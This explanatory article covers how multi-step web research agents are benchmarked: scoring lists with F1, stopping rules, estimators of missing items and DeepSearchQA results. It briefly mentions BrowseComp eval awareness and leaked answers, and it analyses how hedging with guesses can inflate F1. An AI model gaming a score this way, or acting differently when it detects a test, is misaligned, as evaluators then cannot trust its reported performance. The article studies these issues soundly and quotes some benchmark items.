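# Evaluating AI agents on multi-step web research, from planning to deciding when to stop

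## What a research agent does and what these benchmarks ask of it

A research agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that searches the web and reads pages in a loop until it gives an answer. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI all offer one. People use them for questions that a single search won't answer, such as which clinical trials of mRNA vaccines began in 2024. Researchers measure the agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers prepared in advance. This works well when the answer is one name or number. When the answer is a list, the agent has to find every item and judge when none is left. A grader who sees only the finished list can only partly check how well the agent did either.

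*Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as systems that combine reasoning, plans that change as results come in, and repeated use of tools to gather and analyse outside information. Under this definition, they produce comprehensive work on open-ended tasks, often a long report. Reports are hard to grade because two good ones on the same subject may have few sentences in common. Benchmarks with checkable answers require the same abilities but a narrower output, either a short answer or a list, which a grader can compare with a reference.

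### One question, step by step

*Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes a research agent's operation as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes some text. If the text contains a request for a tool, such as a search engine, the software around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until an ending condition is met, and the user then gets the answer. The model retains nothing between calls, so the text that the software passes back must contain everything the agent has learned about the question.

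A question from *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can compile complete lists of answers, shows the work this involves. Someone choosing small countries for a vaccination study wants every country with 1 to 2 million inhabitants, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank figures for 2023. The reply should exclude countries without an immunisation figure for that year and contain only a comma-separated list.

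The agent starts with a plan. Each of the three conditions rules out countries, and the order in which the agent applies them changes the amount of work. Few countries have between 1 and 2 million people, so filtering by population first leaves a short list to look up. Gupta and colleagues break the task down in that order.

The agent then searches, which Huang and colleagues say it can do in two ways. It can send its query to an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another, and get structured results back quickly. It can also operate a browser, loading and clicking through pages much as a person would, which is slower but reaches content that no API supplies. The World Bank publishes its figures both through an API and on web pages.

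Next, the agent has to read and extract the country, the figure and the year from what may be a very long table. The year is easy to get wrong because such tables often show the most recent value available, which for some countries isn't from 2023. The agent also has to merge duplicates. Eswatini, which has a little over a million people, appears in older pages as Swaziland, and an agent that fails to connect the names will list the country twice.

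Next the agent checks every remaining country against the question's exact wording, because small differences matter. For example, the question allows a life expectancy of exactly 75, but the paper's shorthand for the task uses "greater than 75".

The stopping decision is the agent's choice to end its search and answer. Gupta and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "it does not exist". The two can look alike in the country question. An empty cell in the World Bank's immunisation table for 2023 is a finding that removes the country from the list. An agent that treats a page that failed to load as the same finding may drop a country that belongs. Early stopping means answering while findable items or needed evidence are still missing. The opposite fault is hedging, or adding doubtful items to an answer in case they are correct.

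Finally, the agent writes its list. Real runs are less orderly than this. For example, an agent may find during the final check that it copied a column for the wrong year, and go back to reading.

### The software around the model

The harness is everything in this loop except the model: the search engine, the page reader, the memory, the instructions and the limits. One limit is the search budget, the maximum number of searches or other tool calls the agent may make. An agent that reaches its budget stops whether or not it has finished, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the agent ran out of budget or chose to stop. The search record, which many papers call a trajectory, can show which happened. It logs the agent's queries, the pages it read and its reasoning steps.

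The harness also determines whether the agent searches the live web or a fixed collection of documents that is the same for every agent. People use these systems on the live web, but its pages change and disappear, so agents tested in different months don't take quite the same test. Gupta and colleagues reduce this problem by tying questions to dated sources, such as "World Bank data from 2023", but concede that a reference answer can still go out of date when a website changes its content.

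A fixed collection removes that drift, and searching it is much faster and cheaper. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, compared training a small research agent on stored pages with training it on live search. With stored pages, the average time the agent spent waiting for search results during one attempt at a question fell from 186 seconds to 0.8, and the cost of searches in training fell from $4,548 to $17.52. The agents trained on stored pages did as well on the live web as those trained there. This reduces the concern, for training, that a fixed collection may be easier or stranger than the internet, at least when the stored pages come from web searches an agent would probably make. However, a test score from a fixed collection still depends on what its builders put in.

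### Scoring a list

The items that an agent submits form its answer set. The benchmark's reference list is the answer key. Three measures compare them. Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent submitted, and it is the measure of completeness. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

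Suppose the answer key to the country question held five countries (an invented number), and an agent submitted four, three of them in the key. Its precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and its recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, which keeps an agent from scoring well by submitting every country it can find. An agent that pasted in a list of 200 countries would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.025. The ordinary average of those two numbers is 0.51, while F1 is 0.05.

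Many benchmarks also report a fully correct rate, the share of questions on which the submission matches the answer key exactly. The agent in the example would get no credit under that measure.

Before doing this arithmetic, a grader has to decide whether each submitted item means the same as one in the answer key, for example whether "East Timor" matches "Timor-Leste". Benchmarks mostly use a language model, called a model judge, to do this.

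### From single facts to complete lists

Early tests of factual accuracy used questions with single answers rather than lists. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short questions with one indisputable answer each. Gupta and colleagues say this format makes grading cheap, objective and easy to automate. But a model can answer many such questions from memory or with one search.

OpenAI's BrowseComp, from April 2025, has 1,266 questions, each with one short answer that is hard to find but quick to check. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have leaked onto the public web.

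Chuan (2026), in *Iris*, gives a recipe for similar training questions that shows what makes them difficult. The recipe starts with a web page and the pages it links to, and combines facts from them into a chain. It then replaces every name except the answer with a description, so that no clue can be solved by searching for matching words. The training set includes only questions that a reference model fails from memory but solves when given the evidence.

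BrowseComp scores used to vary widely between systems. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, which collected results in November 2025, lists OpenAI's Deep Research at 51.5% and its ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. A year later, the leading systems have similar scores near the top of the scale. As of October 2026, the highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard is 93.3%, from several copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 working together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% as a single agent. LLM Reference, another tracker, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 92.1% with a search budget of 500 steps.

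These figures belong to a model and a harness together. Steel.dev records several models under more than one set-up:

| Model | Lower BrowseComp score | Higher BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% (one agent) | 93.3% (several agents) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% (one agent) | 88.5% (several agents) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% (one agent) | 92.2% (four agents) |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% (full history in view) | 91.2% (older history condensed) |
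| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% (older history condensed) | 78.6% (history discarded when too long) |

The last two rows concern context management, the part of the harness that handles a record too long for the model to read at once. Chuan found that it improves scores on these benchmarks by more than most of the reported gaps between systems, and for Qwen's model it changed the score by almost ten points. Chance also matters, since a score near 92% on 1,266 questions has a sampling margin of about 1.5 points either way. The order of the top few systems is therefore weak evidence of which model searches best, although the rise from about 50% to above 90% is far too large for either context management or chance to explain.

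Even a 93% score on BrowseComp can't show whether an agent searched exhaustively. Each question has one correct answer and the agent submits one, so precision and recall are both 1 or both 0. An agent that found the answer by luck in its second search gets the same mark as one that first ruled out every other candidate. The clues also help the agent decide when to stop, because it can reasonably quit once a candidate fits all of them. An agent answering a list question has no such help, because finding a third country that meets the conditions is no evidence about whether a fourth exists.

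Some single-answer questions require a wide search. One of Gupta and colleagues' examples is the question of which US state has the most Fortune 500 headquarters per capita, excluding states with no corporate income tax. To be sure of the answer, an agent has to compare all the remaining states. But an agent that compared only six likely states and picked the right one would get full marks, and graders couldn't tell from a wrong answer how many states it had skipped. Researchers built benchmarks that require complete lists to address this gap. Each missing item lowers recall, so the score reflects how much of the answer the agent missed.

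### Closed and open candidate lists

Some list questions have a closed candidate list, meaning that anyone could write down the possible answers beforehand. DeepSearchQA includes questions about US states with low road-death rates and about Canada's thirteen provinces and territories. The country question is also closed, given the World Bank's list of countries. On such questions, deciding when to stop is mostly a matter of keeping track, since the agent can go down the list and finish when it has reached a verdict on every candidate.

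When the possible answers form a very short closed list, an agent can succeed by luck. In another DeepSearchQA question, the agent must identify which years from 2020 to 2023 combined steep growth in NVIDIA's share price with solid growth in US output. Four candidate years allow only sixteen possible answer sets, counting the empty one, so a blind guess will sometimes be exactly right.

When the candidate list is open, nobody can write down the possible answers in advance. Examples include the mRNA vaccine trials and semiconductor companies with low price-to-earnings ratios and a presence in Southeast Asia. The agent doesn't know how many answers there are. Finding nothing new in its latest searches is weak evidence that it has found them all if those searches are similar and lead to the same pages. They could all miss a trial that its sponsor registered under an unusual description.

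An open question can become a closed one during a search. Gupta and colleagues also give the example of finding cities with Amtrak stations in the state where a certain LaMotte established a fort. This question becomes closed once the agent has identified the state and found Amtrak's own list of stations there. Looking for such a list early is part of the skill. A high score on closed questions is good evidence of careful checking, but much weaker evidence that an agent can judge when an unbounded search is complete.

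### Grading the outcome or the process

DeepSearchQA and BrowseComp both grade only the submitted answer. Gupta and colleagues chose this partly so that agents of any design could compete on equal terms. They acknowledge that the score can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. In the country question, an agent that looked up every figure would get the same score as one that wrote down a half-remembered list from its training data, as long as the lists matched.

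Grading the process means judging the search record, including which queries the agent made, which pages it opened and what evidence it had when it stopped. Gupta and colleagues propose collecting this data to diagnose failures, but basing the score on the outcome. Their caution makes sense because a process grade needs a standard for a good search, and good searches vary. One agent may download a single World Bank table while another opens a separate page for each country. Both can be thorough, but a grader that counted pages would score the second higher.

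## What the scoring rules reward, and when it pays to stop

Because most of these benchmarks grade only the outcome, an agent's best strategy depends on the formula that turns its list into a score. F1 is easiest to analyse in counts. Let c be the number of correct items the agent submitted, s the total number it submitted and g the number in the answer key. Precision is then c/s and recall is c/g. Putting these into the harmonic mean and simplifying gives

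F1 = 2c / (s + g)

An agent that submits 8 items, all correct, when the key has 10 scores 16/18, or 0.889.

The formula penalizes missing items and wrong items almost equally. If the correct list has ten items, an agent that leaves one out scores 18/19, or 0.947, and an agent that finds all ten but adds a wrong one scores 20/21, or 0.952. But the person who asked may care much more about one kind of mistake. For example, a doctor looking for reports of a drug's side effects can throw out an irrelevant report in seconds but has no way of noticing a missing one.

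DeepSearchQA computes F1 for each question and then averages the results, so a missed answer lowers the score more on questions with few answers. Missing one answer lowers F1 by 0.33 when the question has two answers and by 0.01 when it has fifty.

### When a guess is worth submitting

Suppose the agent has one more candidate, which has probability p of being correct. Submitting it raises s by one for certain and c by one with probability p, so the expected score becomes 2(c + p) / (s + g + 1). That is higher than the current score exactly when

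p > c / (s + g) = F1 / 2

For the agent with 8 of the 10 items, the threshold is 0.444, so a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 44.4% chance of being correct. A correct guess raises the score to 18/19 (0.947), and a wrong one lowers it to 16/19 (0.842). A guess with a 50% chance of being correct therefore gives 0.895 on average, slightly more than the 0.889 for leaving the item out.

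*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general version for a system that assigns accurate probabilities to its candidates. The best list contains the candidates whose probability is at least half the F1 that list achieves. An agent could build it by adding candidates, most likely first, until one falls below half the list's current expected F1. This threshold changes as the list grows. If the agent above first adds a candidate with a 60% chance, its expected F1 rises to 0.905 and the threshold to 45.3%, so adding a 45% guess would no longer raise expected F1, though it would have before.

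F1 gives an agent the most incentive to guess when its search is least complete, because a guess is worth adding whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. That threshold can't exceed 50%, since F1 can't exceed 1, and it is far lower for a poor list. An agent that has found 8 of the 40 items in the key, with no wrong ones, scores 0.333, so any guess with a better than one-in-six chance of being correct is worth adding.

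Whether to include an item also depends on the other candidates. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being correct. It belongs on the list if it is the likeliest candidate, but not if there are many others with a 50% chance, because submitting all of those would give an F1 near 2/3 and a threshold near 1/3. So an agent trying to maximise F1 may list an item that it thinks is probably wrong.

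The best policy is different under the fully correct rate. If the agent's doubts about different items are independent, including an item improves the chance of an exact match only when the item is more likely right than wrong. Including an item with a 46% chance of being right would raise the first agent's expected F1 but lower its chance of a fully correct answer. Exact matches also become less likely as lists get longer. An agent that makes the right decision about each item 95% of the time gets a ten-item list exactly right about 60% of the time, and a fifty-item list only 8% of the time.

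F1 penalizes long lists of unlikely guesses, such as the 200 countries in the earlier example, but hedging with likelier guesses can raise the score. Gupta and colleagues therefore overstate the penalty when they write that F1 "strictly penalizes" agents that submit many guesses to raise their recall. Suppose the agent with 8 certain items has four further candidates and knows that two are right, but can't tell which. Adding all four gives an F1 of 20/22, or 0.909, compared with 0.889 for the 8 certain items alone.

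Lipton and colleagues also proved that a system with no way to tell its candidates apart maximises expected F1 by submitting all of them. This can work well on a short closed list. If 5 of Canada's 13 provinces and territories meet a condition, an agent that lists all 13 scores 0.56 without doing any research, while one that picks five at random averages 0.38. DeepSearchQA separately reports how often an agent finds every correct item but adds wrong ones, which exposes some hedging that F1 alone would reward.

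### Adding a price for searching

Neither F1 nor exact match depends on the number of searches. After one more search, an agent can still submit the list it already had, so its best expected score can't fall. An agent that finds all ten items in 30 searches gets a score of 1 whether it stops there or makes 270 more searches before submitting them.

In practice, extra searching can lower a score because the agent may believe a misleading page or lose track of earlier findings as its record grows. These losses come from handling the results badly, not from searching too long, so an agent that handles them well should keep searching until its search budget runs out.

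People who wait for answers and pay for searches want an agent to stop when more searching isn't worth the time and money. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem for decades, often using fishing as the example. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) reviews versions in which the payoff is the catch minus a cost for the time spent. In the simplest version, which Starr solved in 1974, the number of fish is known and each uncaught fish is equally likely to bite at any moment. The best rule is to keep fishing while the expected catch in the next moment is worth more than the time it takes.

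To apply this to research, suppose a list has exactly 20 items, each search has a 5% chance of finding any given missing item, and the user values one item as much as avoiding ten searches. With three items missing, the next search should find 0.15 items on average, so the agent should continue. With two missing, the expected yield is 0.10 items, which only breaks even, so the agent can stop. A benchmark would count this as stopping early because two findable items are missing, but it is the right choice for that user.

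An agent seldom knows the total, and what it believes about the total changes how it should interpret its own progress. The table applies Ferguson's formulas to an agent that has searched long enough for each item to have had a 50% chance of turning up:

| Belief about the total before searching | Expected items left after finding 5 | Expected items left after finding 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 | 15 | 0 |
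| Around 20, probably between 11 and 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Around 20, but 5 or 45 would be no great surprise | 6 | 18 |

The middle row assumes a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. Under it, the number of items found doesn't help predict the number left, so the best plan is to search for a fixed time. The last row uses a wider distribution called the negative binomial. There, finding many items is a reason to continue, because it suggests that the list is long and many more remain. An agent facing an open question is usually closest to this last case.

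Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, apply a similar comparison to language-model agents. They study how many tools, such as databases and search services, to give an agent before it starts a task, but the arithmetic also fits the choice of how many searches to make. Looking one step ahead, the agent should continue if

(expected gain in value) / (cost of the next step) ≥ λ

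where λ is the price the user puts on one unit of cost. The gain depends on the scoring rule. With partial credit, it is the share of the needed items that the next step is expected to add. With all-or-nothing scoring, it is the probability that the next step supplies the last missing item.

Looking only one step ahead can therefore make an agent stop far too early under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a complete list scores 1, three items are missing, and each search is certain to find one but deducts 0.05. The next search can't complete the list, so an agent looking one step ahead stops. Three searches would earn the full point, minus 0.15. Feng and colleagues train their system on a better comparison, between stopping now and stopping at the best later point.

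Their analysis also implies that an agent's confidence in its list isn't enough to decide whether to stop. Suppose two agents are each 70% sure their lists are complete, scoring is all-or-nothing, and each search lowers the payoff by 0.05. If the next search has a 20% chance of completing the first agent's list, that agent should continue. If the chance is only 2% for the second agent, a single further search would lower its expected payoff. In tests on simulated retail customer service, Feng and colleagues compared their system with one that stopped when its confidence that it had chosen enough tools passed a set level. Their system achieved a higher payoff in all ten settings.

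### Estimating how much is missing

To use such a rule, an agent has to estimate how likely its next step is to turn up something new. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest, and several of their methods require only a count of how often each species has appeared.

Suppose the pages an agent has read contain 40 mentions of correct items. They cover 20 different items, of which 8 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention is of a new item is the number of items seen once divided by the number of mentions, which is 8/40, or 20%. This works because if you leave out each of the 40 mentions in turn, the item it names is missing from the other 39 in exactly 8 cases, one for each item mentioned only once.

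*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) credits the method to a 1953 paper by Good and also shows how to estimate the total number of items from the share of mentions that the known items account for. If 20 known items account for 80% of all mentions, and all items are about equally common, the estimated total is 20 / 0.8 = 25.

Ferguson describes a stopping rule that Rasmussen and Starr built on this estimate in 1979. The rule is to stop when the chance of a new item, multiplied by its value, is no more than the cost of another observation. If the chance is 20%, the agent should continue as long as another mention costs less than a fifth of what an item is worth. The blog post *When Should You Stop Looking for a Possibly-Extinct Species?* recounts how Gotelli, Chao and colleagues applied the rule to the ivory-billed woodpecker. Finding one would be worth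 so much that the cost hardly matters, so the rule is to keep looking as long as any species in the area has been seen only once.

Another method, Chao1, estimates the total directly. It adds to the number of items found the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

20 + 8² / (2 × 6) = 25.3

If many items have appeared once and few have appeared twice, there are probably many that haven't appeared at all. Chao1 gives a minimum estimate, because items that are very hard to find have almost no effect on either count. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains that the estimate is right on average only when all the missing items are equally likely to appear.

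A third method compares two searches. Suppose one search finds 20 items, another finds 15, and 12 are in both. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20 items, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the items, the total is 15 divided by 0.6, which is again 25. Together the searches found 23 different items, so about two are missing. The three methods agree here because the invented numbers are close to what 25 equally common items would produce, but they agree less closely on real lists.

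*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a collection of 2,481 real documents, 120 of them relevant. Five machine-learning programs ranked the documents separately, and after 500 documents they had found 92 relevant ones between them. Of these 92, 40 had been found by only one program and 33 by exactly two. From these counts, Chao's formula estimated a total of 116 relevant documents, close to the true 120. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 103 to 145, so the programs might have found anything from 63% to 89% of the relevant documents. That range is too wide for an agent to judge whether it is nearly finished.

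### Why the web biases these estimates

Bron and colleagues could run five programs that searched independently. Web searches are much less independent, because search engines tend to return the same popular pages for similar queries. Suppose there are 40 items, but two searches lead mostly to pages about the 20 best-known ones. One search finds all 20 and the other finds 15 of them. The overlap method then gives a total of 20, so the list looks complete even though half the items are missing.

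Copying has the same effect. If ten websites reprint one list of 20 companies, the agent sees each company ten times. No company has appeared only once, so Good–Turing puts the chance of a new one at zero and Chao1 gives a total of 20, even though every sighting comes from the same original list. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* describes a related false signal in small samples, which may contain no single sightings by chance.

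Failing to merge duplicates instead pushes the estimates up. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Good–Turing to estimate how many distinct items are still missing from a set of samples, notes that paraphrases left separate inflate the count of items seen once. Suppose that in the 25-item example, the agent fails to notice that two of the items seen twice appeared under different names each time. It then counts 22 items, 12 of them seen once and 4 seen twice, and Chao1 rises from 25 to 40.

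Earlier researchers used these estimators on lists that people had compiled. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) applied them to answers from paid online workers, and Luggen et al. (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, applied them to categories in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery*, tried Chao1 on the live web. Their program looked for makers of semiconductor equipment. It read 144 pages in five rounds and collected 664 names of companies, products, sectors and places, 587 of which it encountered in only one round. Chao1 put the total at 4,042, which implied that the program had found 16.4% of them. It had found 9.7% of the companies on a reference list of 195.

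So the estimate was too optimistic, but the comparison is rough, because the 16.4% covers all four kinds of name while the 9.7% covers only companies, from a list that Qi and colleagues call approximate. Their estimates also differ widely from each other, which is more worrying. A curve they fitted to the same five rounds levelled off at 1,136 names, less than a third of the Chao1 figure, and the confidence interval they report for Chao1, 469 to 1,035, doesn't contain the Chao1 estimate.

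So on the web, these methods are better at showing that a search is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If an agent has merged its duplicates carefully and has still seen many items only once, it should keep searching. If it keeps seeing the same items, it may have found every item, or it may be rereading the same few sources. Searching in another language or checking an official registry would test this better than rewording the last query.

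### Stopping rules from document review

Lawyers who must hand over evidence and researchers who survey medical studies also have to decide when to stop looking. Their advantage over a web agent is that they have all the documents before they begin. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and people read from the top, hoping to stop well before the end.

A popular rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested it on about 20 completed reviews, with a target of finding 95% of the relevant documents. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the target in 39% of cases. A research agent that quits after several fruitless searches follows much the same rule.

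Another common approach is to estimate the total number of relevant studies from a random sample at the start. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of 5 relevant studies in a sample of 100, which suggests 500 in a collection of 10,000. But a sample that small is consistent with anything from about 160 to 1,130. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen considered a larger sample of 1,000 documents, from a collection of 20,000 with 500 relevant ones. They calculated that reviewers would stop too soon 48% of the time and have to read the whole collection 29% of the time.

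Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's own rule is a statistical test. At some point, reviewers stop following the ranking and read the remaining documents in random order. After each one, they calculate how likely it would be to see so few relevant documents if the review were still short of its target. They stop when that probability drops below 5%. The rule missed the target in only 3.3% of cases, but it saved just 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the ranked documents as if they were a random sample missed the target in 1% of cases and saved 17%.

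Finding most of the relevant items often takes much less work than establishing that few are left. In one of their test collections, 47 of the 5,999 documents were relevant. When the reviewers had found 45 of the 47, they had met the target but had no way of knowing it, and 5,029 documents remained. To be 95% confident, they had to rule out that three or more of those were relevant. That would take reviewing about 3,200 more documents, even if all of them were irrelevant.

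Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, use a random sample differently. Reviewers first draw documents at random until they have a set number of relevant ones. They then run the main review separately and stop when it has found enough of those relevant documents. With a sample of 14, they must find all 14 to be 95% confident of having found at least 80% of all relevant documents, because a review that had found only 80% would include all 14 with a probability of 0.8 to the power of 14, or 4.4%. With larger samples they can miss some, and finding 45 out of 50 or 380 out of 457 is enough.

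Lewis and colleagues show that reviewers who stop the first time the share found in the sample reaches the target fall short of it on average. Because they check repeatedly, they tend to stop when the sample share is, by chance, higher than the true recall. With a target of 50% and a sample of 10, the true recall at the stopping point averages about 45%. An agent that recalculated its estimated completeness after every search and stopped as soon as the estimate reached its target would have the same problem.

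Lewis and colleagues also treat finding too many relevant documents as a failure, because the last few take the most effort to find. For one topic, the worst of 100 trial reviews took 14 times as much effort with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. F1 does not penalize finding too many relevant documents.

Reviewers often don't report which stopping rule they used, even in a field with tested rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that let software exclude studies, and 57 didn't specify their rule.

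Both statistical rules depend on random sampling, so they can't give an agent a guarantee for an open question on the live web. Nobody has a complete list of web pages to draw from, and a search engine returns the pages it ranks highest, not a random selection. On a closed question, an agent can pick candidates at random, such as countries it has rejected, and check them again. Researchers who test agents on a fixed collection can also sample that collection themselves.

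### Five causes of one missing item

Suppose an agent has to list the mRNA vaccine trials that began in 2024. The key has ten, and the agent submits nine of them with no errors. The missing trial took place in Japan. Several quite different faults could explain the gap:

| Cause | What happened | Would more searching have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No query planned | The agent searched only American and European registries | Only with a new plan |
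| Page not found | The agent looked for Japanese trials, but the search engine didn't return the right page | Perhaps, with other queries |
| Item overlooked | The agent opened the page and missed the trial in a long table | Only if another page listed it |
| Item wrongly rejected | The agent read the entry but mistook the registration date, in 2023, for the start date | Probably not |
| Search ended early | The next query in the agent's plan would have found the trial | Yes |

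In every row, precision is 1, recall is 0.9, F1 is 0.947 and the answer isn't fully correct. These scores depend only on c, s and g, which are the same each time. Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem, because an average recall of 0.9 over a thousand questions could come from agents that always stop too early, agents that never do, or any mixture of the two.

The search record would distinguish most of these cases, but even with the record, planning and stopping are hard to separate. If an agent's plan leaves out Japan, stopping when the plan is complete is reasonable given that plan. To judge the decision to stop separately from the plan, researchers also need to know what the agent would have found if it had continued.

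An example from Gupta and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the causes of an agent's failure. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists with papers in a certain library, except those who had held a particular professorship. It found all the botanists but filtered the list incorrectly. Gupta and colleagues label this a failure of the stopping criterion, although the agent had not searched too little.

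On a question about the punctuality of American airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and gave up. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of its tools. But Google's Gemini Deep Research agent came across the same data, went on to other sources, and got part of the answer, so GPT-5 Pro probably failed at least as much because it stopped searching as because it couldn't open the file.

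## DeepSearchQA, a test of complete answer lists

Gupta and colleagues found both of these failures while testing agents on DeepSearchQA. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in December 2025, together with a new version of its Gemini Deep Research agent, and described it in a paper the following month. The benchmark has 900 questions in 17 fields, including politics, finance, health, history and media. Anthropic, Perplexity and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have since reported scores on it. They don't all use the same measure, and the published scores for a single model can differ by about 40 points.

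### How the questions work

Each question is a chain of steps, and the result of one step determines what the agent has to look up next. In one example, which requires different data at each step, someone wants to move house. The agent first finds the cities in a 65-city index where the average home costs less than £200,000. From those, it takes the five English cities with the most green space, then the three of those five with the highest employment. Finally, it removes any city with a clean air zone.

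An early mistake in such a chain can both add a wrong city to the final list and remove a right one. For example, if the agent wrongly keeps an expensive city with a lot of green space, that city takes one of the five places from a city that belongs there. If the answer key had three cities, replacing one of them with a wrong city would lower F1 from 1 to 0.67.

About 65% of the questions have a set of items as their answer. The rest have a single answer, so F1 on them can only be 1 or 0. Many sets consist of everything that meets a condition, such as every country with a population in a certain range. Others combine the answers to several smaller questions. In one question, the agent must find how many research chairs each of five named Canadian universities gained or lost between 2008 and 2012. Because the question names the universities, the agent doesn't have to judge when its list is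 complete.

Google tied the answers to dated sources and checked them in three phases. First, three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. The team then compared their results with that answer. Finally, where the two differed, the team decided whether the reviewer had made a mistake, the proposed answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, and dropped the ambiguous questions.

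This is better than asking someone to check a finished answer, because a reviewer who has seen the answer tends to look for evidence that supports it. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers disagreed, and reviewers who all rely on the same incomplete table will agree on the same incomplete list.

The model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's response. It records whether the response includes each correct item, then lists everything in the response that doesn't belong. Those records are enough to calculate precision, recall and F1. A different judge or different instructions would probably change the scores.

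### The abilities it is meant to test

Gupta and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks did not isolate three abilities. The first is collation, which means building a master list from many sources, often hundreds, when no single source has every item. The second is de-duplication, which means recognising that two names refer to the same thing. The third is deciding when to stop without any signal that the search is complete.

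The questions printed in the paper require less collation than that description suggests. Many name the source to use, and the one about NVIDIA's share price names two websites. An agent still has to find the right pages and combine the figures correctly, which may be hard, but it doesn't have to assemble the answer from hundreds of places.

The scoring may also fail to penalise unmerged duplicates. Gupta and colleagues write that they often saw such duplicates, which inflate lists and lower precision. However, their instructions are for the judge to list as wrong only items that aren't in the correct answer. Suppose Eswatini is correct and an agent submits both Eswatini and Swaziland, two names for the same country. A judge that follows the instructions has no reason to count Swaziland as wrong, so precision stays at 1. The duplicate lowers the score only if the judge fails to match the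 names.

### Four categories of result

Besides calculating F1, the graders put each response into one of four categories. The table applies them to a request for the planets of the Solar System. Gupta and colleagues supply the answer with Pluto added, and the other answers are invented:

| Response | Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight planets | Fully correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
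| All eight planets and Pluto | Correct with extraneous answers | 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Four planets | Partially correct | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Seven planets and Pluto | Partially correct | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pluto and Ceres | Fully incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that gave up halfway and an agent that confused Mercury with Pluto can both be graded partially correct, so the number of partially correct answers doesn't measure how often agents stop early.

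Gupta and colleagues treat the category for extraneous answers as a measure of hedging. That fits another of their examples, an agent that gives Australia's capital as "Canberra or Sydney". The paper counts such double answers as failures, although the F1 formula alone would give this one 0.67. But an agent that adds Pluto to a list of planets may be confidently wrong rather than hedging.

### The first results

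Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, ran the first evaluation. The paper gives every column in this table except the partially correct share, which is what remains after subtracting the other three categories from 100%:

| System | Fully correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.09% | 10.30% | 13.66% | 9.95% | 81.90 |
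| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 8.12% | 12.57% | 14.13% | 78.98 |
| GPT-5 | 59.41% | 6.56% | 14.12% | 19.91% | 73.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.56% | 9.89% | 20.77% | 12.78% | 76.86 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 11.74% | 23.93% | 20.09% | 66.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.92% | 5.90% | 22.91% | 45.27% | 42.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.01% | 4.18% | 21.15% | 50.66% | 40.20 |

The top two systems were fully correct about equally often, given a margin of error of around three points either way on those rates. Google's agent led on F1 mainly because fewer of its answers contained nothing correct. The share of such answers differed by about four points, more than chance would usually produce.

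The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5 got more answers fully correct than Gemini 3 Pro, but its F1 was lower because it failed completely more often. A user who needs a finished list might prefer GPT-5, but Gemini 3 Pro might be better for a list the user plans to check and extend.

Gupta and colleagues draw attention to the gap of almost 16 points between the F1 and the fully correct rate of Google's agent. They call it the "last mile problem" and blame missed items and unwanted extras. The gap isn't a good measure of either. It equals the share of answers that were neither fully correct nor fully incorrect, multiplied by their average F1:

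81.90 − 66.09 = 23.96 × 0.66

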